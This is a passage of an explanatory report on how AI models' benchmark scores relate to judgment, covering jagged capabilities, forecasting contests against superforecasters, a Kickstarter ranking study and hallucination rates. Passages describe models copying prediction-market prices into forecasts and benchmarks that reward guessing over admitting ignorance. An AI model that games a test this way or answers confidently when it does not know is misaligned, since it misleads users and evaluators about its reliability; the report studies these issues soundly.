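| AIME 2025, out of 15 | 6.24 (3.5) | 13.20, z = 1.99 | 14.25, z = 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% (22.8) | 41%, z = −1.02 | 75%, z = 0.47 |
| Jaggedness index J | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

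With two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z values, and it fell because Gemini improved far more on the puzzles than in maths. That was almost inevitable, because a perfect AIME score gives a z of only 2.50, which left the older model little room to improve in maths and plenty in the puzzles. The limit of 3 on z has a similar effect, since a model more than three standard deviations above people on every task would get a J of 0, however much its margins differed.

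The result also depends on which people the models are compared with. The AIME average comes from strong maths students, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would have a higher z in maths, and J would probably be higher too. The researchers present the example as an illustration, not as a finding about AI in general.

Progress on other weak points has been mixed. Stanford HAI reports that the best agents' success rate on OSWorld, one of the desktop benchmarks METR used, rose from about 12% to 66.3%, within 6 points of people's. Other weaknesses remain large. A Gemini model won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Robots succeed at 89.4% of handling tasks in one software simulation, but at 12% of real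 household tasks.

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) uses four axes instead of one, covers more tests, and compares models with several groups of people. According to the index, by late August 2026 the best models were above every human group on scientific knowledge, including committees of experts. On long agentic tasks, they were just reaching the level of skilled generalists. On visual puzzles, they had probably passed average adults but were still below experts, and on current trends they would reach the level of individual experts in spring 2027.

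Leading models are therefore catching up with people in the areas where the models are weaker. This is very uncertain, because there are few human scores for agentic tasks and the program's runs gave different results for the puzzles. The lead in science is also narrower than it sounds, because the underlying tests reward broad recall. On GPQA Diamond, skilled generalists score 22%, slightly worse than guessing.

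A model's performance can also be uneven within a single field, even among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's mostly software-related tasks, meaning that it was estimated to succeed about 50% of the time on tasks that take a person that long. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% success rate therefore mostly reflects which tasks it was given, and how long a task takes a person is a poor guide to whether GPT-5 can do it.

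In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) argues that larger models could become more reliable without becoming more even. He compares a model's knowledge to the supports of a bridge. Between supports, the model has to guess from what it knows nearby, and the guess is less reliable on longer spans. If the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the weak areas matter more to users than the average span of 5 metres suggests. Doubling the number of supports everywhere cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres, which makes every part of the bridge safer but leaves the long spans four times as long as the short ones.

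The conclusion depends on new knowledge arriving without regard to where the gaps are, but developers can look for failures and train on them. This can make the gaps more even, like adding a support under the longer of two spans. If the spans are 2 and 8 metres, a support in the middle of the longer one leaves spans of 2, 4 and 4 metres, so the longest goes from four times the shortest to twice the shortest.

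## Do models that are strong at coding and other tests also show better judgment?

Judgment is the quality of the conclusions someone reaches under uncertainty, before anyone can check the answer. Models that score higher on general benchmarks usually make better forecasts. It is much less certain whether coding scores in particular predict good judgment. Only one study appears to have compared them with real business outcomes, and it covered 19 models and 30 projects.

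### Scoring judgment with forecasts

A tester can check a program by running it. Advice on whether to enter a market is harder to grade, because the result may take years to arrive and also depends on luck and on how well the company follows the advice. Forecasts avoid much of this difficulty, because the forecaster commits to a probability that testers can later compare with what happened. Testers can grade rankings of uncertain prospects, such as start-ups in order of expected success, in the same way. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger add in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that a model cannot have memorised the answers, since no training data can include an event that hasn't happened yet.

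The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the true chance of the event is q, the average score over many such events is

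(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero only if the forecaster reports the true chance, so exaggerating confidence worsens the expected score. The second term is luck, which no forecaster can remove. Even a perfect forecaster scores 0.25 on a fair coin toss. We can therefore learn very little about anyone's judgment from a handful of forecasts.

### Better models usually forecast better

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, asks models 500 questions every two weeks. Half come from public data series (for example, whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual in a given month), and half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms (for example, whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030). The institute adjusts Brier scores for difficulty to compare forecasters who answered different questions.

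*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.68 between ForecastBench accuracy and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) across 23 models, with a wide 95% interval of roughly 0.35 to 0.85. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. If one factor explained that correlation, a typical benchmark would correlate with the factor at about 0.85. Forecasting seems to follow general capability less closely, but forecasts are also noisier than exam answers because luck affects every outcome.

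Their own benchmark replaces world events with Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations expand, trade and fight. A model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and answers questions about later turns, such as whether a civilization will have more than 25 cities by turn 240. The game then continues and supplies the answers at once. The table gives the rank correlation between the ECI and accuracy on yes-or-no questions for 31 models:

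| Turns ahead | Correlation with the ECI |
|---|---|
| 0 (reading check) | 0.55 |
| 30 | 0.63 |
| 60 | 0.43 |
| 90 | 0.42 |
| 120 | 0.34 |
| 150 | 0.29 |
| 180 | 0.46 |
| 210 | 0.56 |
| All forecasts together | 0.48 |

The correlation is highest for the nearest forecasts, but it doesn't decline steadily after that. Each figure could be off by about 0.3 either way. All the questions come from 11 game worlds, so one or two unexpected wars could change the results for an entire forecast horizon.

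The reading check covers facts already in the report, and scores on it correlate with the ECI about as strongly as forecasting scores do. Some of the link between capability and forecasting may therefore come from weaker models misreading the report. Release dates probably contribute too, since the 31 models range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6.

A larger benchmark built on the same game suggests that forecasting follows general capability more closely than some related skills do. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 475 game worlds. Artificial Analysis's general index had a rank correlation of 0.84 with skill at forecasting quantities, such as a civilization's wealth, and 0.75 with skill at forecasting events, such as the capture of a city. It had almost no correlation with skill at working out the civilizations' hidden personalities (0.07) or each world's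 hidden rules (0.15) from behaviour.

The correlation of 0.07 is weak evidence that reading personalities is a separate ability. With only 11 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.55 to 0.64. The task also contains little signal, which by itself lowers correlations. Even a program with privileged information about the civilizations' behaviour put only 59% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

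Li and colleagues also compared their composite score with real-world forecasting results, but their data do not clearly support their conclusion that the score captures forecasting ability beyond general capability. On three leaderboards, with four or five matching models each, the general index correlated with forecasting results at 0.96 to 0.99, and their score at 0.86 to 0.95. On a fourth, the general index did far worse (−0.65), but that comparison had only three models. The high correlations come partly from including very weak models, which do badly on everything.

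### How models compare with the best human forecasters

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In late 2025 they led ForecastBench with a Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best model. The gap was still 0.017 in early 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above them on market questions. The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, on different questions from those given to today's systems.

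The forecasting platform Metaculus gives people and AI the same questions at the same time. In its latest results, from 1 December 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.94) (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, people still had an edge, with four of the ten professionals outscoring every bot. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August.

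Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that top systems on ForecastBench may be copying prediction markets. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells human forecasts, but the problem is real. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt, and that it gave the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions. Copying is less likely to explain the results on data series, most of which have no betting market. It is also less likely to explain the Metaculus tie, because Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

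The leading forecasting systems are more than single models, so their parity with superforecasters doesn't show which benchmark scores go with good judgment. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems.

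### Ranking 30 Kickstarter projects

The most direct evidence on coding and business judgment comes from *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* by Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026). They asked models and people to predict which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a site where the public funds new products. The projects had launched after every model's training data ended and were still raising money. The researchers registered all the predictions before the outcomes were known.

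GPT-5 wrote a summary of about 500 words for each of the 30 projects, leaving out the project's name, the platform and the money raised so far. Each of 19 models then compared all 435 possible pairs of projects in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons per model. In each comparison, the model wrote a short analysis and predicted which project would raise more money. Each model's ranking ordered the projects by their number of wins.

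Two groups of people worked from the same summaries. In the first, 346 managers made three comparisons each, which the researchers combined into one ranking. The second was three investors, who were current students or recent graduates of a leading MBA programme and had experience in fields such as banking, consulting or venture capital. Each investor ranked all 30 projects alone, on camera and without digital help.

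| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

Most of the GPT-5 models scored between 0.67 and 0.71. Combining the best model's ranking with the best investor's gave 0.67, worse than the model alone. The lead over the managers is statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the lead over the best investor falls just short of significance (p = 0.063). Three investors are also too few to show how well experienced investors do in general.

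A simple rule would have done almost as well as the leading models. Thirteen of the projects were physical products, and the rest were apps, websites or other software. The eight projects that raised the most were all physical products. Ranking every physical product above every piece of software, and treating projects of the same type as tied, gives a rank correlation of about 0.63. This overstates how well the rule predicts, since it is easy to find a rule that fits once the results are known. But the result suggests that part of the models' success came from knowing what kind of product does well in crowdfunding, which is a narrower skill than strategic foresight.

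People did better on another measure, the money raised by a forecaster's top five picks as a share of the money raised by the actual top five. The managers' picks reached 85%, about level with the leading models and far above the best investor's 50%. Two projects, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, together raised 78% of the top five's money, so a forecaster who picked both was almost certain to do well on this measure, however poor the rest of the ranking.

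### Did coding scores predict foresight?

Csaszar and colleagues then checked which benchmarks predicted the models' success in the tournament:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with foresight | Variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard expert questions | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge | 0.20 | 0.04 |

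Only the correlation with Humanity's Last Exam is statistically significant. The paper concludes that foresight depends on connecting ideas across fields and that skill at following algorithmic rules does not predict it.

The tournament was too small to support the claim about coding. With 19 models, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.30 runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.7, so the true link could be absent or strong.

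The claim that Humanity's Last Exam is the stronger predictor has better support. The models' scores on it correlate with their LiveCodeBench scores at about 0.84. When two predictors overlap that much, a gap as wide as 0.57 to 0.30 in their correlations is unlikely to be chance. Williams's test, which compares two correlations from the same sample, gives a p-value of about 0.025.

That p-value is calculated as if the 19 entries were independent, but they aren't, because three are GPT-5 at different reasoning settings and two more are smaller versions of it. The gap may also depend on a few models. GPT-5 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.1 all scored above the sample's average in coding and below it on Humanity's Last Exam, and all did much worse than the tournament's leaders. Csaszar and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory.

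A rough measure of general capability, the average of each model's standardised scores on LiveCodeBench and Humanity's Last Exam, also correlated moderately with success in the tournament (about 0.45). This correlation is weaker than the one for Humanity's Last Exam alone, but it is compatible with the link between general capability and forecasting on ForecastBench.

**Correcting for unreliable measures.** Luck in the tournament also weakens every correlation with its results. A model that ranks ventures well can score badly because one odd product succeeds. Spearman's correction, from the rifle range example, adjusts for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. A measure's reliability is the correlation we would expect between two equivalent versions of it.

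Csaszar and colleagues ran the models on a second set of 26 projects, and the models' standings in the two tournaments correlated at about 0.54. If we take 0.54 as the tournament's reliability and assume 0.95 for the benchmarks, the square root of their product is 0.72, so even a perfect link between coding and foresight would appear as a correlation of only 0.72. Dividing the observed correlations by 0.72 raises the one for coding from 0.30 to about 0.42 and the one for Humanity's Last Exam from 0.57 to about 0.79.

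These corrected figures are only a rough illustration. The reliability estimate of 0.54 comes from 19 models, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The second set of projects was also harder to rank because more of them raised almost nothing, which may have lowered the reliability estimate. The correction doesn't strengthen the evidence, because it increases the estimate for coding but also widens its interval to between about −0.25 and 0.9.

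### Different tests of judgment rank models differently

Other studies offer little evidence about coding, because forecasting leaderboards rarely report coding scores. No comparable study of policy judgment seems to exist. But several models appear in more than one forecasting contest, and their results differ so much between contests that any link with coding may depend on which test of judgment a researcher chooses.

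The Claude models ranked near the bottom of the language models in the Kickstarter tournament. In spring 2026, however, Metaculus ran 65 bots with the same prompt on questions about current events, and one based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second. That bot used extended reasoning and a news service, and a version without the extended reasoning came tenth.

Gemini 2.5 Pro won the Kickstarter tournament but came last of nine models on ForecastBench-Sim's numerical questions, such as how much money a civilization will have. Its average error was about twice that of the best model, OpenAI's o3. The nine models also ranked differently on yes-or-no questions about the same games.

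Luck or differences in settings could explain some of these reversals. The tests may also require different skills. Ranking consumer products requires a sense of what people will buy, while forecasting current events requires finding and weighing news. A numerical forecast requires a range of likely values as well as a best guess. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) examines how strong models can set that range badly for rare disasters.

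Models of similar strength are also hard to rank from a single contest. In the Metaculus comparison, the GPT-5.1 bot averaged 11.3 points and the GPT-5.2 bot averaged 8.6 at the same reasoning setting, but their 95% intervals overlap widely. General capability predicts large differences in forecasting skill, but it does not reliably predict which of two leading models will forecast better.

### From short forecasts to strategic advice

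Someone who asks a model for strategic advice usually needs more than the probability of an event next month. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far are mostly short-term and mostly from data series with plenty of history. It adds that no benchmark tests deciding which questions to ask. In Good Judgment's own trials, models wrote ambiguous questions and assumed that non-existent data were available.

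Accuracy over short periods may not carry over to longer ones. In ForecastBench-Sim, the average Brier score of nine models rose from 0.205 for forecasts 30 turns ahead to 0.287 for forecasts 150 turns ahead, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. The models were evidently too confident about the distant future. Game turns don't correspond to months or years, so this result doesn't show how far ahead models can usefully forecast in real life. But it is a reason not to assume that success over a few weeks extends to a ten-year plan.

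Advice also involves conditional forecasts of what will happen if the client does something. Real events can rarely show whether these forecasts are right, because the client takes only one course of action. Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the main things researchers still need to test. Csaszar and colleagues note that their tournament left out competitors' reactions and the client's ability to carry out a plan.

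A game can settle conditional questions, because researchers can save it, change one thing and play both versions. Li and colleagues did this in CivWorldBench with changes such as adding money to a civilization's treasury. They scored the predicted effects as

1 − (total error in the predicted effects / total size of the actual effects)

A forecaster who always predicts no effect scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. When the models could see the whole map, all 11 scored below 0, and nine scored below −0.3. Most of them predicted the direction of the effect better than chance, but they exaggerated its size and reacted just as strongly to sham changes that should have made little difference. Stronger models tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.76 between this score and the general index. The correlation between the index and accuracy in predicting the direction was only 0.34.

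GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose sharply, from −0.60 to 0.13, when it had a manual on how the game works and tools for calculation. Much of the weakness may therefore come from not knowing how a particular world works. A company could partly remedy this by giving a model detailed information about its own business.

Li and colleagues also tested advice directly. An AI player made a plan and then revised it, either alone or with advice from one of four models. The last column of the table shows how much each adviser's help changed the player's game score, compared with revising alone:

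| Adviser | General index | Forecasting score | Change in game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 30% | +1.40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 45 | 34% | +1.28 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 40 | 24% | +0.19 |
| Kimi K3 | 44 | 37% | −0.66 |

The best forecaster, Kimi K3, gave the least useful advice. With only four advisers and 36 game worlds, the ranking could easily be luck, but individual cases show that useful advice can require more than a good forecast. In one game, the player had been given the probability of losing its cities under certain conditions and had treated the loss as certain. Claude Opus 5 identified the mistake and recommended spending the remaining gold on one well-placed defender, which saved two cities. In another game, GPT-5.6 Sol recommended raising taxes to pay for defences against an attack that never came, and the player's research suffered.

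## Where do stronger models show no better, or worse, judgment?

Stronger models usually forecast better on average, but greater general capability doesn't always bring better judgment. When a quantity has been growing explosively, stronger models tend to give worse ranges for its eventual value. Models of equal general strength can also differ greatly in how often they guess when they don't know an answer.

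*Safetywashing* (2024) describes a way to check whether more capable models do better on safety benchmarks. The method uses the first principal component of results on ordinary benchmarks, such as LogiQA and Winogrande, as each model's capability score, then calculates the rank correlation between that score and the safety benchmark score. A high correlation suggests that the safety benchmark mostly measures capability. A low one suggests that it measures something else or is noisy, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to do worse on it.

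### Forecasting explosive growth

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger made the same kind of comparison for forecasting, using the ECI as the capability score. Their 29 models scored from 114 to 155. Each model forecast a quantity by giving five percentiles. The 90th percentile, for example, is a number that the result has a 90% chance of staying below, by the model's estimate.

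The researchers scored these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the result will be x or less, y is the actual result, and the bracket equals 1 if y is x or less and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold. Lower scores are better, and the score has no upper limit.

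Suppose two forecasters each give a 20% chance of more than 3,000 cases of a disease, and 2,000 occur. Both get a Brier score of 0.04 on that yes-or-no question. But the first forecaster's 90th percentile was 5,000 cases, and the second's was 100,000. When the result is below the 90th percentile, the penalty is a tenth of the gap, so the first forecaster's penalty is 300 and the second's is 9,800. When the result is above it, the penalty is nine-tenths of the gap. With 8,000 cases, the second forecaster's penalty would still be larger (9,200 against 2,700), even though only the first forecaster's 90th percentile would have been too low. The CRPS is twice the average of such penalties over all percentiles.

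In the table, a positive correlation means that stronger models forecast better:

| Test | Models | Correlation between the ECI and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Freeciv game worlds, furthest horizon | 28 | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | 26 | −0.57 |
| Straight-line growth with a crash | 29 | +0.59 |
| COVID-19, 60 national series | 28 | −0.49 |
| US measles, 16 weeks ahead | 28 | −0.40 |

In the same Freeciv games used in ForecastBench-Sim, stronger models did worse on questions about the four quantities that can collapse: treasury (correlation −0.46), territory (−0.36), population (−0.12) and number of cities (−0.10). They did slightly better on the number of technologies, which can never fall, and on the overall game score. Only the treasury result is statistically significant on its own. Without the treasury questions, the overall correlation weakens to −0.26, which could be due to chance.

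**The epidemic test.** The researchers then simulated 50 epidemics to find out what causes the problem. On each day,

new infections = β × susceptible people × infected people / population

where β is the rate of transmission. Infections grow almost exponentially at first and slow down as susceptible people run out. In each simulation, an intervention also cut β by 30% to 70% at some point between days 70 and 149. The models saw 60 days of rising numbers, with no hint that they described a disease, and forecast up to 210 days ahead. If cases grow by 15% a day, they double about every five days, and 210 more days of such growth would multiply them more than five trillion times. The simulated populations had at most a million people.

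The control series grew in a straight line before dropping suddenly. Stronger models did better on it, so a crash alone does not cause the problem. (The paper gives the control's correlation as 0.59 in one appendix and 0.52 in another, and calls it null in a third, but never reports it as negative.) A permanent drop gave a correlation of 0.70. The researchers did not test explosive growth that never breaks, so it is unclear whether explosive growth alone would cause the problem.

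Among the tests on real data, the measles result is the most informative because the researchers used every suitable season in every state from 1928 to 1962, before there was a vaccine, rather than choosing outbreaks for their severity. This gave them 1,339 seasons. The correlation is moderate and depends somewhat on which models are in the sample. It weakens to −0.20 without the three Mistral models and is −0.53 with only the strongest model from each of 16 release lines. Tests on housing prices in 19 cities and on 12 episodes of hyperinflation gave results in the same direction, but the researchers consider these samples too small for precise estimates.

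### Why the upper end of the range goes wrong

Stronger models' extra error is mostly at the top of the range. They set higher 90th percentiles than weaker models do, but their 10th percentiles are nearly the same.

About 90% of results should fall below a 90th percentile forecast, but on average only 61% did in the game and 21% did for measles. Stronger models set higher limits and so came closer to 90%, but they still scored worse because some of those limits were far too high. On measles, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a Grok 4.1 model each had an average error of more than 100,000 cases, compared with about 400 for the Mistral models. Each model's score is an average, so a few extreme forecasts can determine its rank.

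Yes-or-no scoring reverses the result. On the game's own yes-or-no questions, stronger models did better, as they did in ForecastBench-Sim. The researchers also converted the percentile forecasts for the four collapsible quantities into yes-or-no ones. Model strength correlated at +0.50 with the Brier score and −0.51 with the CRPS, even though both scores came from the same answers.

For measles, the researchers tried nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the actual results. Stronger models did better at all nine. The CRPS covers every threshold, so the stronger models' extra error probably comes from levels that almost no real outbreak reached. Merrill and colleagues recommend that forecasting benchmarks use the CRPS or test several high thresholds. Judging by their results, those thresholds would have to be very high to reveal the problem.

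Which score matters depends on the decision. On this evidence, someone who wants to know whether cases will pass 3,000 should prefer the stronger models, but a hospital that uses those models' 90th-percentile forecast to decide how many beds to stock could waste a lot of money.

**Does prompting help?** Telling the models what the numbers described removed the problem for COVID-19 and reduced it for measles, housing and the simulated epidemics. It did not help with hyperinflation, where an explicit hint that the trend might break made the forecasts worse. Lack of knowledge can't explain this, because four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers when asked what had been happening in the countries' economies. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that currency reform might end Brazil's hyperinflation of the late 1980s, but then followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million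 times too high.

Longer reasoning also made little difference. The researchers had run the tests on real data with reasoning at its lowest setting, so they reran three strong models on some of the measles data with extended reasoning. The correlation at 16 weeks moved only from −0.25 to −0.22.

Some of the problem may be a habit that models acquire in post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Merrill and colleagues compared base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 in two sizes on 100 simulated epidemics. At 210 days, post-training had made the error at least ten times larger in 41% of the epidemics for the 70-billion-parameter model and in 63% for the 405-billion-parameter one. It never increased the error that much on straight-line growth. But the larger model also had a larger error without post-training, with a median of about 680, compared with about 190 for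 the smaller base model. Changing the post-training might therefore remove only part of the problem.

These tests don't show how often models fail this way in ordinary use. The researchers chose COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation because a collapse had already happened in each, whereas most business forecasts concern quantities that grow slowly. The models tested are also dated, as the strongest scores almost 20 points below the current ECI record. Better-trained models may no longer fail this way.

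### Guessing when they don't know

Good judgment includes recognising when you don't know something. AA-Omniscience tests this with 3,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The calculation excludes correct answers, so a rate of 50% means that a model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it did not answer correctly, not that half of its answers are wrong.

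GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives the rates for three other leading models as 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. It also gives figures from which we can work out what each of the three does with 100 questions:

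| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |

When Opus 5.5 gives a full answer, it is wrong about one time in five, compared with one in 25 for Argon. Which model is the better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, Opus is slightly ahead, by 48 points to 46. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm, Argon leads by 42 to 13.

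The figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and Opus 5.5 are for the "max" effort setting, and those for the Gemini models are for "high". Effort controls how much a model reasons before it answers. "High" was the top setting available for Argon, but different developers' settings don't represent equal amounts of reasoning. More effort doesn't necessarily help on this test. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra's score for right answers minus wrong ones on an earlier version of the test was 44 at "high" and 43 at the next setting up.

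The clearest evidence that general capability doesn't predict how often a model guesses comes from Argon and GPT-6 Astra, which both scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in September. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 15% for Argon and 51% for Astra on the earlier version of the hallucination test, which still included some questions that had become too easy.

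Guessing doesn't change in a consistent direction as models improve:

- GPT-6.2 Astra gained five points on the Intelligence Index over GPT-6 Astra, and its hallucination rate rose from 50% to 59%.
- Gemini 4 Carbon scored nine points higher than Argon, and its rate rose from 4% to 11%.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 38 points *lower* than that of its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

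More knowledgeable models aren't reliably more likely to admit ignorance. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* describes GPT-5.5 as more knowledgeable than its peers but less likely to do so.

A drop of 38 points between two versions of a model suggests that developers can largely control how much a model guesses. They also have a reason to encourage guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out that tests with no penalty for wrong answers reward models for attempting every question. If a model has a 20% chance of being right, guessing raises its expected score on such a test by 0.2 points. If each wrong answer loses a point, the same guess lowers the expected score by 0.6 points, and guessing raises it only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

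Artificial Analysis' index gives developers only a weak incentive to reduce guessing. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives factual accuracy a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. The rise in GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate from 50% to 59% therefore lowered its index score by less than half a point.

A model with a high hallucination rate may still have a good sense of its own uncertainty and answer anyway. Testers could check by asking for a probability with every answer. If the wrong answers came with much lower probabilities than the right ones, the model would need a stricter rule for when to answer, which is probably easier to train than the ability to tell what it knows.

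A model that declined every question would score 0%, so a low rate doesn't prove good judgment either. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the earlier version of the test, at 1%.

### Forecasts on different subjects

Forecasting skill may also depend on the subject. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 yes-or-no questions from prediction markets, 25 in each of six categories. The models were GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They answered once from memory and once with up to ten news excerpts from before the question was written. The averages below come from the published results for each model:

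| Category | Average accuracy without news | Range across models without news | Average accuracy with news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 85% | 84–88% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 64–72% | 58% |
| Politics | 67% | 64–72% | 68% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 52–68% | 49% |
| Sports | 52% | 48–60% | 59% |
| Finance | 47% | 40–56% | 59% |

Accuracy varied much more by subject than by model. Without news, average accuracy differed by 38 points between geopolitics and finance, while the models never differed by more than 16 points on any one subject.

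The models may do better on geopolitics than on finance because the questions are easier, rather than because they understand geopolitics better. Many geopolitics questions ask whether something dramatic will happen soon, and it usually doesn't, so a forecaster who always said no might do well. Whether a share index will close above a given level is often close to a coin toss. To separate skill from easy questions, researchers would need to compare the models with a simple rule, or with people who answered the same questions.

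GPT-5 had no clear advantage over GPT-4.1 when answering from memory. It got 94 of the 150 questions right and GPT-4.1 got 99, although GPT-5 scores 12 points higher on the ECI. A difference of five questions could easily be chance. Stronger models forecast better on average on ForecastBench, which covers far more questions and models. Karkar and Chopra's results are therefore weak evidence against a general link between capability and forecasting, but they are a reason to check whether the link is equally strong in every subject.

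Accuracy is the safer measure because some of the paper's Brier scores can't be right. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right, so its Brier score could not exceed 0.34 if it gave each answer it chose a probability of at least 50%. The paper reports 0.40. The prompt used the word "confidence", but the scoring treated the number as the probability of yes, so a model that was 85% confident in a no may have been scored as if it had given yes an 85% probability.

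News helped in finance and sports but hurt in entertainment and technology. GPT-5 was the only model to improve overall, from 94 correct answers to 99, while the other three each gave three to six fewer correct answers. Perhaps stronger models are better at using new information, though these differences are also small.

Karkar and Chopra describe several ways news misled the models. One question was whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. A model correctly answered no from memory. After reading headlines that such a rise was likely, it switched to yes, giving too little weight to the difference between discussing a policy and adopting it. Another question was whether applications to MATS would open in March. A model first interpreted MATS as an academic programme and correctly answered yes. It switched to no after reading news excerpts that were mostly about the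 Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials.
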